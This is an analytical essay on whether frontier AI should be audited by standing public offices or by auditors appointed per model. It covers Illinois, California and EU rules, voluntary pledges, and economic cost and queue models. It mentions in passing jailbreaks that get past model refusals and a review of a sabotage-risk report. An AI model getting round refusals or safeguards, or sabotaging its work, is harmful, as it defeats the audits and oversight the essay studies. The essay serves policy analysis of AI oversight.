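# Who should audit frontier AI: standing offices or auditors appointed for each model

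## The two designs and five ways to compare them

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The companies that train these models, called developers, also run most of the safety tests and decide when to release the models. In an audit, somebody independent of the developer examines a model, its safeguards or the company's conduct against a standard or a claim, and reports a conclusion.

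There are two broad ways to staff such a check. A standing office has permanent salaried auditors who cover a continuing stream of models or companies. An appointed (or "ad hoc") auditor is an outside person or firm hired for one model, company or period. Neither design has much of a track record in AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says that frontier AI auditing in the paper's full sense did not exist yet, though a growing field of outside assessment did. Most of the evidence on the choice between the two designs therefore comes from fields where auditors and inspectors have worked for decades, such as company accounts, banks and nuclear plants.

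### What an auditor looks at

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024), which compares nine auditing regimes in high-risk industries, sorts AI audits by whether they target the model, security or governance. Model audits examine what the model can do and how it behaves, such as whether it can write working attack code and whether the filters that should block such a request hold up when someone tries to get round them. Security audits cover the systems that protect the model's weights, as well as the weights themselves, which are the learned numbers that make up the model and which a thief could run without any of the developer's safeguards. Governance audits examine the developer's conduct, including who may approve a release, what happened after the last incident, and whether staff follow the written safety policy. Brundage and colleagues add computing hardware, because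 a company that cannot account for its computing power may have training runs that nobody outside knows about.

They also want auditors to look at the whole company, to avoid what they call an abstraction error, in which the auditor judges the thing examined correctly but misjudges the risk. A developer has many models, including test versions, variants for particular customers and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An auditor who passes the flagship may never see a riskier model. Even if the auditor tests the right model, the developer might swap a filter or connect the model to a new tool a week later.

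How quickly an audit finding goes out of date depends on what was audited. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, rate model-level audits as costly and the quickest to go out of date, since people keep finding new jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's refusals) and developers keep changing the models. Governance-level audits cost less and stay current for longer because decision rights rarely change. These ratings are based on the authors' judgement rather than measurement. They still matter to the choice of design because Gomez and colleagues give a figure of one major model release roughly every 110 days, and at that pace somebody has to ask the model-level questions again several times a year.

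### Audits, evaluations and internal audits

*Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem* points out that people sometimes use "auditing", "evaluation" and "red teaming" (attacking a system to find its weak points) as synonyms and sometimes use them for very different activities. In the narrower sense, an evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves, and it produces a fact such as the model's success rate on a set of hacking tasks. An auditor uses facts like this, along with documents, logs and interviews, to judge whether a claim is true or whether the developer meets a standard. Safety engineers have long used a similar idea. In comments to a US agency, the software security firm Trail of Bits quotes IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-critical systems, which describes a functional safety audit as a "systematic and independent examination" of whether procedures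 comply with the planned arrangements and suit their objectives.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, once had to state publicly that it had not audited GPT-4 or Claude, although it had run early tests on both. Its staff had worked under confidentiality agreements, with no right or duty to tell anyone outside the companies what they found. There was no formal expectation that the results would affect release. The staff also lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation, and they never saw the final version of OpenAI's model. But when METR (2025) later reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage risk, it had the unredacted report, a draft of an internal critique of it, written answers to questions and interviews with key employees. Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first real audits, at the lowest of their four levels of assurance.

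Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, makes the same distinction but calls the two parts generating facts and analysing evidence. He doubts that one organisation should do both, since the skills seem so different, and he finds it odd that *Frontier AI Auditing* combines the two. Stein and colleagues divide the work into three steps: developing the audit, collecting the evidence and judging it. If they are right that different people can do different steps, the right choice of auditor may vary from step to step within a single audit. A standing office could, for example, judge the evidence itself and pay specialists to run the tests.

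Developers can also have an internal audit department. In the version that Gomez and colleagues describe, a chief audit executive reports directly to the board, and the department has in principle unrestricted access to company information. The company can outsource some or all of this work, and it still counts as internal audit because it serves the company's own board. Brundage and colleagues consider such departments too dependent on the company to give outsiders credible assurance. So in the comparison of standing offices with appointed auditors, "in-house" means salaried staff of the auditing body, not the developer's audit department.

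### Four choices that people run together

Most of the debate about AI auditing has been over whether auditors should be public or private. Stein and colleagues want public bodies to take a direct part in safety-critical model tests, especially those that need deep access to the model, and think that private auditors under public oversight may handle much of the governance and security work more efficiently. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues want private auditors to do most of the auditing under government supervision, because governments struggle to recruit enough experts and keep pace with the technology. Both positions should be treated with some caution. Stein and colleagues did not measure how well any of their nine regimes performed, and *Frontier AI Auditing* has several authors who work at organisations that could expect to do the auditing.

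The larger problem is that "public" and "private" each combine four independent choices. The first is who employs the auditor, which could be a government, a firm or a non-profit. The second is who selects and pays the auditor. This appointing body may be the developer, a regulator or an independent pool, and the two roles can be split, as when a regulator picks the firm and the developer pays. The third is how long the engagement lasts, and the fourth is whether the auditor works inside the company or elsewhere.

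| Arrangement | Who employs the auditor | Who selects and pays | How long | Where |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resident examiners at a large bank | Public regulator | Regulator | Permanent | On site |
| METR's team at Anthropic | Private non-profit | Developer selects; METR has its own funders | Continuing | On site |
| Short test through a developer's public interface | Private firm or non-profit | Developer | A few weeks | Remote |
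| Audit that a regulator commissions | Private firm | Regulator | One model | Either |

The METR row fits neither side of the public–private argument. Reuters reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* (October 2026) that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and access close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The comparison fits the on-site work but not the selection, because regulators send bank examiners, whereas Anthropic chose the METR employees.

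It also has features of both designs. METR's people are appointed auditors, because a developer engaged them for one company. But they are salaried, stay on, and come to know the systems, which are the usual reasons for wanting a standing office. Salary alone cannot be the test, since an accounting firm has salaried staff too. A standing office has an ongoing role in the work that begins before anyone asks for a particular audit and continues after it ends. An appointed auditor has such a role only if someone creates it, and that person can decline to renew it.

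### Five criteria

Stein and colleagues call an audit effective if it assesses the relevant benefits and harms accurately while keeping cost and delay low. They expect these aims to conflict because the most independent auditors may be slower and less flexible, and private auditors do poor work when they share an interest with the company. Testing this requires quantities that researchers could count under either design.

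Cost means cost per completed audit. For an appointed auditor, this is the fee plus the start-up cost, which is the time and money a new auditor spends on contracts, vetting and learning the developer's systems. For a standing office, it is the whole yearly budget, including idle months, divided by the number of audits completed that year. A hypothetical office with a yearly budget of $12 million spends $1.2 million per audit if it completes ten in a year, and $400,000 if it completes thirty. Under both designs, the cost also includes the developer's staff time. Brundage and colleagues estimate, "with very high uncertainty", that an engagement of several weeks to a few months costs $300,000 to $600,000, a deeper one costs $1 million or more, and continuous access costs several million dollars a year. Because deeper audits tend to cost more, a fair comparison has to be between audits of the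 same depth.

Speed is the time from request to report. Measuring from the first day of testing would leave out the weeks an appointed auditor spends on contracting and the time a request waits in a standing office's queue. As an example of the intervals involved, METR published its reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report on 20 October and 5 November. Whether that is fast depends on the decision the report should inform. A two-month wait may be acceptable for a model already on sale, but it is too long for a release decision due in three weeks.

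Quality is harder to measure because nobody has a full list of a model's flaws. A workable measure covers both the flaws an auditor finds and the flaws the auditor reports, since an auditor can look carefully and still leave out an awkward result. Both can be estimated from back-checks, in which someone else repeats part of the audit, and from failures that come to light later. False alarms should count against the auditor, because otherwise an auditor could get the best score by reporting the most flaws, whether or not they were real.

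Independence is freedom from the audited party. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Assessing AI* (2025) offers a concrete test of it, which is whether the developer controls which systems the auditor examines, what questions the auditor may ask, and whether and how far the findings become public. Anthropic's three tiers of outside evaluators differ in their freedom to publish. Reuters reports that evaluators in the first tier need the company's approval, while those in the upper two do not, though Anthropic can require redactions, which they may dispute in public. Another indicator is how much an auditor depends on one client's fees. Brundage and colleagues note that other professions treat a client who supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees as a threat to its independence, and that AI auditors may find such a limit hard to keep when there are so few frontier developers. These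 indicators do not detect capture, the slow drift of an auditor's judgement towards the interests of the audited party, which can happen even when the auditor's formal rights are perfect. Detecting capture would require checking whether an auditor's findings soften over years at the same company.

Accountability concerns who answers for a bad audit, and to whom. One can ask whether a named person signed the report, whether anybody inspects the working papers, and what penalties have in fact followed. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" for AI, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the American body that oversees the auditors of listed companies. The new body would have the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. That remedy suits appointed firms but not a public office, which has no accreditation to lose and whose head answers to a minister or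 a legislature.

### One release under each design

A hypothetical developer gives notice on 1 March of a new model that it plans to release on 1 June. It claims that its safeguards stop the model from helping anyone make a biological weapon, and the audit has to establish whether they do.

Under a standing office, the notice goes to people who audited the previous model. They already have security clearances and working accounts, and their notes list what the developer promised to fix last time. They can settle the scope within days. Their likely problem is a backlog of other audits. If two other developers gave notice in February, the office's only biosecurity specialist may be busy until late April, and the office cannot easily hire and vet a second one by then.

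With appointed auditors, the appointing body responds to the same notice by looking for a team that knows both biology and language models and has no ties to the company. A developer that appoints its own auditors may well choose a team it has worked with before. Lawyers negotiate access, confidentiality and the right to publish, and the team goes through vetting and waits for accounts. Its members begin to learn how the safeguards fit together only after this, whereas standing staff learned it while auditing the previous model. The advantage is that the appointing body can hire three biologists for this model and three experts in computer intrusion for the next, without paying any of them between audits.

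After that, the two audits are much alike. The auditors run tests with the safeguards switched on and off, read the developer's safety case (its structured argument, with evidence, that the model is safe enough to release) and interview the staff who wrote it. The developer may correct factual errors in a draft of the report, and its objections go into the record. The published report gives the scope, the level of assurance, the conclusions and the reasoning, with sensitive passages blacked out.

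In July the developer loosens a filter that had been blocking too many harmless questions from students. If the rules require it to report such changes, the standing staff learn of the change and can reopen the file. The appointed team's contract ended in June. Its report describes a configuration that no longer runs, and the new one goes unaudited until somebody orders another audit.

Then suppose that in September an outside researcher shows that the safeguards never worked in some languages. The head of the standing office has to explain to whoever oversees it why the office missed the problem, but the same staff will probably audit the next model. The appointed firm faces whatever penalties its contract or its accreditor provides. Whether it gets the next job depends on how much the appointing body minds the mistake. A regulator probably would mind, but a developer that got the clean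 report it hoped for has less reason to.

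## Who audits frontier AI developers under present laws and pledges

As of December 2026, no frontier developer in the United States was legally required to let outsiders audit it. Illinois has enacted such a requirement, but it starts in 2028. California has passed laws on who may work as an AI auditor, but they don't require anyone to hire one. The European Union has a code that commits its signatories to outside evaluation, and company chiefs have made their own pledges. Three public AI institutes also examine frontier models, though only the EU's can legally demand access. When the auditor is private, the developer nearly always chooses it.

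### Illinois: a yearly audit from 2028

The strictest rule so far is Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. It applies to companies that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must hire a third party to audit it every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. Illinois took much of the rest of the law from California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, but neither requires an audit, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

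The audit is mostly about governance. Each large developer has to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how it decides that a model is dangerous, how it responds and how it protects the model's weights. It then has to follow that framework, and the auditor reports whether it has substantially done so. The auditor also assesses the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority. But the law doesn't require the auditor to judge whether the framework's danger thresholds are sensible or whether a particular model is safe. A developer with a vague framework may therefore pass more easily than one that made precise promises.

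Yearly audits suit governance questions better than they suit model testing, because governance findings go out of date more slowly. At the release rate Gomez and colleagues give, about three major releases would occur between one audit and the next. The law has no provision for an extra audit when a developer releases a model or has a serious incident.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor, and no official has to approve the choice. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety, so an accounting firm could qualify by bringing in specialists. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The developer can still switch auditors the following year. It can also keep the same auditor indefinitely, because the law has no rotation rule.

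The ban on financial interests would clearly exclude an auditor that owns shares in the developer. It's less clear whether it would exclude a business partner, because the Act does not define "financial interest". NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that in September 2026 Anthropic announced an embedded evaluation partnership with Accenture, a consulting firm that already worked with another part of Anthropic to promote its AI tools to businesses.

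The Act entitles the auditor to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may make the auditor read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. The Act doesn't mention interviews with staff. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks access to people matters most. He told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that an auditor can get as little done with a million documents as with none. An Illinois auditor could argue that interviews are necessary too, but would have to persuade the developer, which is also its client.

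The lead auditor signs the report, which lists the people involved, their conflicts of interest and the methods they used. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. The developer makes the redactions itself and must describe and justify them. It may redact only to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer may redact what they see on the same grounds.

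A bad report does not automatically require the developer to fix what the auditor found or hold back a model. But breaking its own framework is a violation, so a bad report gives the Attorney General evidence for a lawsuit. The penalty is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company the law covers, $1 million is 0.2% of yearly revenue. Brundage and colleagues think a deeper audit costs about the same amount, so a developer that skipped its first audit might save as much as it lost, leaving aside the damage to its reputation. The Act has no penalty for an auditor whose findings are wrong.

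The Illinois law requires large developers to pay the state agency their share of the cost of administering the Act. A similar fee might fund a standing office or a pool of appointed auditors, but Illinois uses the money for administration and leaves each developer to pay its own auditor.

A developer can comply with the Illinois law through a federal law instead, if the federal law includes audit requirements at least equivalent to the state's. The Frontier Act, a bill in Congress, would put testing requirements into federal law, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. The bill had not become law when Illinois acted, and testing requirements alone would not meet the Illinois condition, which requires audits.

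### California: rules for auditors, no duty to hire them

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. SB 813 tells California's Government Operations Agency to designate "independent verification organizations", auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), states explicitly that no developer has to engage one. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls it a voluntary framework.

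Under SB 813 the developer picks the organisation and may pay it market rates, but again not on terms that depend on the result. The organisation must be independent of the developer in its operations and management, and every year it must report its methods and any relevant changes in its funding to the agency and the legislature. The agency must also set up procedures, which Illinois lacks, for suspending or ending a designation, for example after a conflict of interest or a lapse in cybersecurity. California does not require developers to use a designated organisation.

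A developer might hire a designated organisation anyway because an audit could help it in court. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, the developer's audit to a recognised standard is relevant to the case but not conclusive. This gives developers a reason to have an audit, but whether they have a reason to want a thorough one depends on how closely judges examine it.

The second law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), anyone who sells or conducts a covered audit must be registered from 2029. SB 813 uses "covered AI audit" for an audit of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General. State-licensed accountants who meet certain conditions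 are exempt from some requirements, and their own licensing board investigates complaints against them.

AB 1405 covers conflicts of interest more broadly than the Illinois law. It includes any financial, business, employment or other relationship that could reasonably be expected to impair the auditor's independence, and a partnership like Accenture's would at least be subject to that test. Earlier versions of the bill would have barred auditors from working for an audited company for twelve months after the audit, but the digest of the enacted version mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting such a job during the audit.

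Any comparison of the cost of a standing office with the cost of appointed auditors should include the cost of the office that supervises the auditors. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reports the agency's estimate that an earlier version of the register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. That would pay for between eight and 33 audits at the price Brundage and colleagues give for an engagement of a few weeks to a few months. The comparison is a bit unfair, since the register covers auditors of every kind of AI system and registration fees are supposed to help pay for it.

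### What California's expert group advised

Nine days after signing these laws, Newsom issued an executive order to speed up their implementation. The agency now has until 1 May 2027 to publish its criteria for verification organisations and until 1 December 2027 to finish the main work on the register, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. The order also asked for recommendations on harder questions by 16 November, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). One question was whether to make frontier developers embed a designated verification organisation in their labs for regular audits and evaluations, according to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*.

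The four experts were Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich, and Newsom released their report on 18 November. They want the state to set baseline standards and developers to undergo independent testing and verification at every stage of training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Neither that account nor CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists a recommendation for or against requiring evaluators to work on site. Testing at every stage would be hard without some lasting presence, but that could mean repeated remote access.

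The experts want the state to license verification organisations and revoke the licence of any that loses its independence or expertise. They also suggest that the state consider assigning auditors to evaluations, so that developers no longer choose their own auditors. CalMatters reports that Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs so that the work continues. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the Assembly member who wrote AB 1405, says evaluators have told her much the same.

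Even if the state assigned auditors, developers might still pay them. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, goes further and wants companies and governments to pool money for audits, an idea that Anthropic has endorsed, according to Jefferson Public Radio. The expert group suggested adding a surcharge to the fees that developers pay auditors, but it would spend the proceeds on CalCompute, a planned public computing service. I doubt that audits are a good thing to tax, because as long as they are voluntary, a surcharge gives developers a reason to buy fewer or smaller ones.

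All of this is advice. The legislature was due back on 7 December, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers. The parts of his statement that CalMatters quotes don't mention auditors.

### The European code and the AI Office's own powers

The EU's AI Act makes providers of the most capable general-purpose models assess and reduce "systemic" risks, roughly those that could affect the whole Union, but it does not itself require an outside evaluator. That requirement comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies may sign as one way of showing that they comply with the Act. Appendix 3.5 of its safety chapter commits signatories to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations" (quoted in Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier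 AI*). Companies can decline to sign, as Meta did in 2025, which is why NPR could describe outside evaluation in the EU as recommended but not required.

Under the Code, the signatory appoints evaluators for each model rather than on a fixed schedule. This is closer than Illinois's approach to the purest form of the appointed design, in which each engagement covers one model. The Code's evaluators also test the model, whereas an Illinois auditor checks whether the company follows its own framework. A signatory does not need outside evaluators if its model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if the signatory looked early for qualified evaluators and could not find any. The second exception could matter a good deal. Andrew Freedman, whose non-profit Fathom has pushed for verification organisations, told NPR that the field has only a few dozen organisations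 worldwide.

Article 92 of the AI Act lets the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, evaluate a general-purpose model itself. It can do so to judge compliance when the documents it has requested are not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. It can demand access to the model through its API or other technical means, including source code. It can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a particular model on its behalf.

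After a bad result, the Commission can require the provider to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the provider, including for refusing access, up to 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the limit would be €300 million, about a hundred times the highest Illinois penalty. But the Act scheduled these enforcement powers to begin only on 2 August 2026, so there has been little time to see whether the Office will use them.

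### Pledges without legal force

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on AI safety. The companies promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether they follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. NPR describes the steps as voluntary and the document as a signal that there would be no government regulation for now. Each company can choose its own auditor, and breaks no law by choosing none or ignoring the auditor's findings.

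Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies have all the bargaining power over evaluators, and that changing this would take laws that require evaluations and set their extent. NPR adds that no such laws exist. Illinois has enacted an audit mandate, but NPR is right about model evaluations, since no American state requires a frontier developer to submit a model for outside testing before release.

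Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has promised that his company will host embedded assessments, in which outsiders get access close to an employee's. He called this a unilateral commitment, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a similar one soon afterwards. Charnock and colleagues recommend that such assessments run continuously, with a detailed public report at least every quarter and a senior employee formally accountable for the company's response. Neither company has committed to these terms, and both can still choose the evaluators and end the arrangement.

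The Illinois law could indirectly make some of these promises legally binding. A large developer must describe in its framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and from 2028 it must follow that framework. If Anthropic writes permanent embedded evaluators into its framework, for example, dropping them would violate the law. But the company could change the framework first, since the law allows material changes as long as the developer publishes them with a justification within 30 days.

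### The public institutes

Of the arrangements so far, only the AI Office's is a standing office. The other two main candidates are the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both test frontier models, but they mainly do evaluation and research, not audits.

The British institute grew out of a task force that the government set up in 2023 with £100 million. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and it tests what frontier models can do, studies how well safeguards hold, and advises the government. By 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff. Developers give it access by agreement, including to some models before release. It is not a regulator and cannot stop a release because of what it finds.

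CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a science agency that writes technical standards. It has no regulatory powers over AI companies and, like the British institute, depends on the developer's consent. When the Commerce Department renamed the centre CAISI in June 2025, it told the staff to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests for national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Congress had allowed its predecessor up to $10 million in 2024. By Brundage and colleagues' estimate, that would pay for ten of the deeper audits and leave nothing for research.

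The EU's AI Office is the exception, because its access rests on the powers in Article 92. The Commission put the office's staff at more than 125 people in 2025. These staff also coordinate national authorities and support European AI companies, so fewer of them could evaluate a frontier model.

Some of the usual arguments for a standing office apply only in part to the British and American institutes because of how they get access to models. The government pays their staff, who do not need the developer's money and carry what they learned from one model to the next. But government salaries do not secure the institute's access. If a developer can decline to send the next model, the institute has some of the same reasons to stay on good terms with it that Saurous described for private auditors.

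All three offices also use outsiders for some of the work. The British task force announced early partnerships with Trail of Bits and with ARC Evals, the group that later became METR. In the United States, the predecessor of CAISI chose the data company Scale AI in February 2025 as its first approved outside evaluator. Four months later Meta, itself a developer, agreed to buy 49% of Scale, which shows how quickly an appointed auditor's independence can change. In 2025 the AI Office offered contracts worth about €9 million for technical help with AI safety, split into lots by subject, such as cyber offence and loss of control. The standing offices therefore already mix the two designs by keeping a permanent core and hiring specialists for particular risks, much as an Illinois audit firm might.

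### The arrangements compared

The table uses the four choices from the previous section. "Developer" under selection means no official has to approve the auditor for that particular job.

| Arrangement and legal force | Who employs the auditor | Who selects and pays | How long | Where |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315: binding, audits from 2028 | Outside firm or non-profit | Developer | One audit a year, renewable without limit | Either; developer may insist on its premises |
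| California SB 813 and AB 1405: rules for auditors, no duty to hire one | Outside firm, non-profit or academic body | Developer | Set by contract | Set by contract |
| California expert group: advice only | Licensed outside body | State might select; developer pays | Every stage of development | On-site work possible but not settled |
| EU Code, Appendix 3.5: binds companies that choose to sign | Outside firm or non-profit | Developer | One model | Set by agreement |
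| AI Office's own evaluation: binding | Commission, or experts it appoints | AI Office | One investigation by a permanent office | Through technical access it can demand |
| White House accord: voluntary | Outside auditor or evaluator | Developer | Left to the company | Left to the company |
| Anthropic and OpenAI pledges: voluntary | Outside firm or non-profit | Developer selects; some evaluators have their own funders | Continuing at Anthropic; less settled at OpenAI | On site |
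| UK AI Security Institute: access by agreement | Government | Institute, from public funds | Permanent office, no guaranteed access | Set by agreement |
| US CAISI: access by agreement | Government | Centre, from public funds | Permanent office, no guaranteed access | Set by agreement |

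## What economic theory predicts about cost, speed and quality

The choice between employing auditors and appointing them is what economists call a make-or-buy problem, in which an organisation can have its own staff do a job or pay an outsider. Theory shows which quantities the answer depends on, but it can't settle the question for AI because nobody has measured them yet. It also shows that some of the advantages people claim for a standing office are hard to get at the same time.

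### Making an audit or buying one

The economist Oliver Williamson studied investments that have value only within one relationship. An auditor who spends six weeks learning how one developer logs its training runs can't sell that knowledge to another developer. The developer can then press for a lower fee, since the auditor would otherwise have wasted the time, and the auditor can press for a higher one, since a replacement would have to learn the systems anew. An auditor who expects this haggling will put less effort into learning them. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) credits Williamson, among others, with the idea that such investments need the protection of a long-term contract.

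This argument supports a lasting relationship, which a salary can provide, but a five-year contract with a firm would also protect the six weeks of learning. The argument also applies to only part of what an auditor knows. A biologist who can tell whether a model's answer would really help somebody grow a pathogen can use that skill at any developer, so she loses little when a short contract ends.

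Another problem, studied by Hart and colleagues, is that a contract can't specify everything the buyer cares about. They imagine a government that needs a service, such as a prison, and can either employ a manager or hire a contractor. Either one can put effort into cutting costs, which saves c but lowers quality by b, or into improving quality, which is worth β after its own costs. The contract can't specify any of this in advance, and it is vague enough that cutting quality doesn't breach it.

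The contractor can take a shortcut without asking anyone and keep the whole saving. To get paid for an improvement, though, the contractor has to bargain with the government, and Hart and colleagues assume that the two split the gain equally. A salaried employee needs permission for both shortcuts and improvements. The employee also has a weaker bargaining position, because the government could replace the employee and still keep part of the gain. If k is the share of the gain that would be lost by replacing the employee, the employee gets k/2 of the gain. The following example applies this to an invented audit, with k at 0.5.

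| Who is deciding | Gain counted from a shortcut that saves $100,000 and does $80,000 of damage | Gain counted from a new test worth $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Society as a whole | c − b = $20,000 | β = $100,000 |
| Contractor | c = $100,000 | β/2 = $50,000 |
| Salaried employee | k(c − b)/2 = $5,000 | kβ/2 = $25,000 |

The contractor has much too strong an incentive to take shortcuts, while the employee has too little incentive to cut costs or improve quality. Hart and colleagues conclude that contractors are always cheaper in this model, but their quality may be higher or lower. They also assume that a shortcut never does more damage than it saves, which may be too optimistic for AI audits. A firm that tests an AI model's safeguards only in English might save $50,000 and miss a flaw that costs the public vastly more. In that case, the contractor's bias toward shortcuts is worse than in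 the economic model.

Their clearest real case is an immigrant detention centre in Elizabeth, New Jersey, which a company called ESMOR ran for the US immigration service. ESMOR won the contract by bidding well below a competitor. The contract specified what kind of workers to hire, but the company stayed within those terms while hiring people who had guarded goods in warehouses. When a riot broke out in June 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone. A rule that an auditor must have "demonstrated competence", like the one in Illinois, could have the same weakness if a firm can meet it with one well-known expert and a team of juniors.

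Whether to contract out then depends on how much damage unseen cost-cutting does and how valuable better methods are. Hart and colleagues favour contractors for rubbish collection, where a cheaper crew does little harm, and for weapons, where innovation matters and the buyer can write performance requirements into the contract. They favour government staff for prisons. They also favour government staff for foreign policy, because the government changes its mind so often that it would always be renegotiating a contract. They reach no firm conclusion on health care, since the potential damage and the value of innovation are both large and patients can't easily judge the treatment.

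AI model audits look most like health care. Outsiders can't easily tell a thorough safeguard test from a lazy one, and the methods are so new that better ones would be very valuable. But some parts of an audit are closer to weapons procurement. If a second team can rerun a fixed set of test questions and get the same score, the buyer can put the requirements in a contract and check the result. The case for salaried staff is stronger for open-ended work, such as searching for an unknown way around a safeguard, where a contractor could stop early without anyone noticing. It's stronger still if the list of risks changes during the year, because employees can switch tasks without a new contract.

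These predictions assume that the buyer wants quality. Hart and colleagues assume the buyer is a public-spirited government, and they expect competition between suppliers to help where customers can judge quality. A developer that chooses its own auditor, as in Illinois, may prefer a mild report to an accurate one, in which case competition between auditors could make audits worse.

### The number of audits that pays for an office

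Suppose that a standing office has a fixed yearly cost F, for salaries, secure rooms and computers, and an extra cost m for each audit, such as travel and outside specialists. If it does n audits a year, it spends F + mn. Appointed auditors cost a per audit, including the fee and all the start-up costs, so n audits cost an. The two designs cost the same when F + mn = an, which gives the break-even number:

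n* = F / (a − m)

The office is cheaper than the appointed auditors only above n*. If a is no higher than m, the office never breaks even.

If F is $12 million, m is $0.4 million and a is $1.6 million (all invented figures), the break-even number is 12 / 1.2, or 10 audits a year. An office that did only five would spend $2.8 million on each.

If the appointing body keeps using the same firms, a falls to $1.0 million, because the firms already have contracts and vetted staff and know the systems. The break-even number rises to 12 / 0.6, or 20. A fall of less than 40% in the cost of an appointed audit therefore doubles the number of audits the office needs to justify itself. At least on cost, the strongest alternative to a standing office is an outside firm that is reappointed every time. Company audits provide some measurements of how much of an audit's cost comes from starting with a new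 auditor.

The real number of audits may well be in this range. At the release rate Gomez and colleagues give, a developer makes about 3.3 major releases a year. If each release is audited, three developers would need about ten audits a year, and six, the number of firms Stein and colleagues assume when they estimate the AI industry's concentration, would need about twenty. But if the law requires only one audit per company per year, six developers need six audits, and appointed auditors are cheaper on either set of invented figures.

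F could be much larger than $12 million. Stein and colleagues think that a public body with a major role in AI auditing would need hundreds of staff in a jurisdiction the size of the United States. Two hundred people at an assumed $200,000 each would cost $40 million a year, which raises the break-even number to 33 if a stays at $1.6 million. But an office of that size would be doing deeper audits, and an appointed audit of the same depth would probably cost more than that. Stein and colleagues asked 11 people who work in or around AI auditing what an audit might require within a few years if the risks turned out to be high. Their estimates for expert attack testing of one model ranged from 10 to 100 people for a month. If an appointed audit of that depth cost $2.5 million, the break-even number would fall to 19.

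The "hundreds" figure is shaky. Stein and colleagues reached it partly by scaling other regulators' staff to the AI industry's revenue, which they put at $25 billion. Scaling up from the about 40 people who oversee cybersecurity at American nuclear plants, for example, gives 1,250 to 2,000 for AI. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that revenue is an imperfect guide, and an office's workload depends more on the number and complexity of models than on their revenue.

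The formula also overstates the difference between the two designs. A private audit firm has fixed costs too, such as its testing software and permanent staff, and has to recover them through its fees. *Fixed Costs, Audit Production, and Audit Markets*, a theoretical and empirical paper on accounting firms, treats such shared costs as something an auditor has to plan across all its clients. An AI audit firm with one client would therefore have to charge that client for all of them, while a firm with six clients could charge each one less. So *a* isn't constant and should fall as the market grows. More audits make a standing office cheaper per audit, but they can also make private firms cheaper.

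### The queue at a standing office

An office that does more audits costs less per audit, but it also keeps developers waiting longer. The simplest standard model of a queue shows how fast the wait grows. Let μ be the number of audits the office can finish in a year when it always has work, and λ the number of requests it gets. The average time from request to report, in years, is:

W = 1 / (μ − λ)

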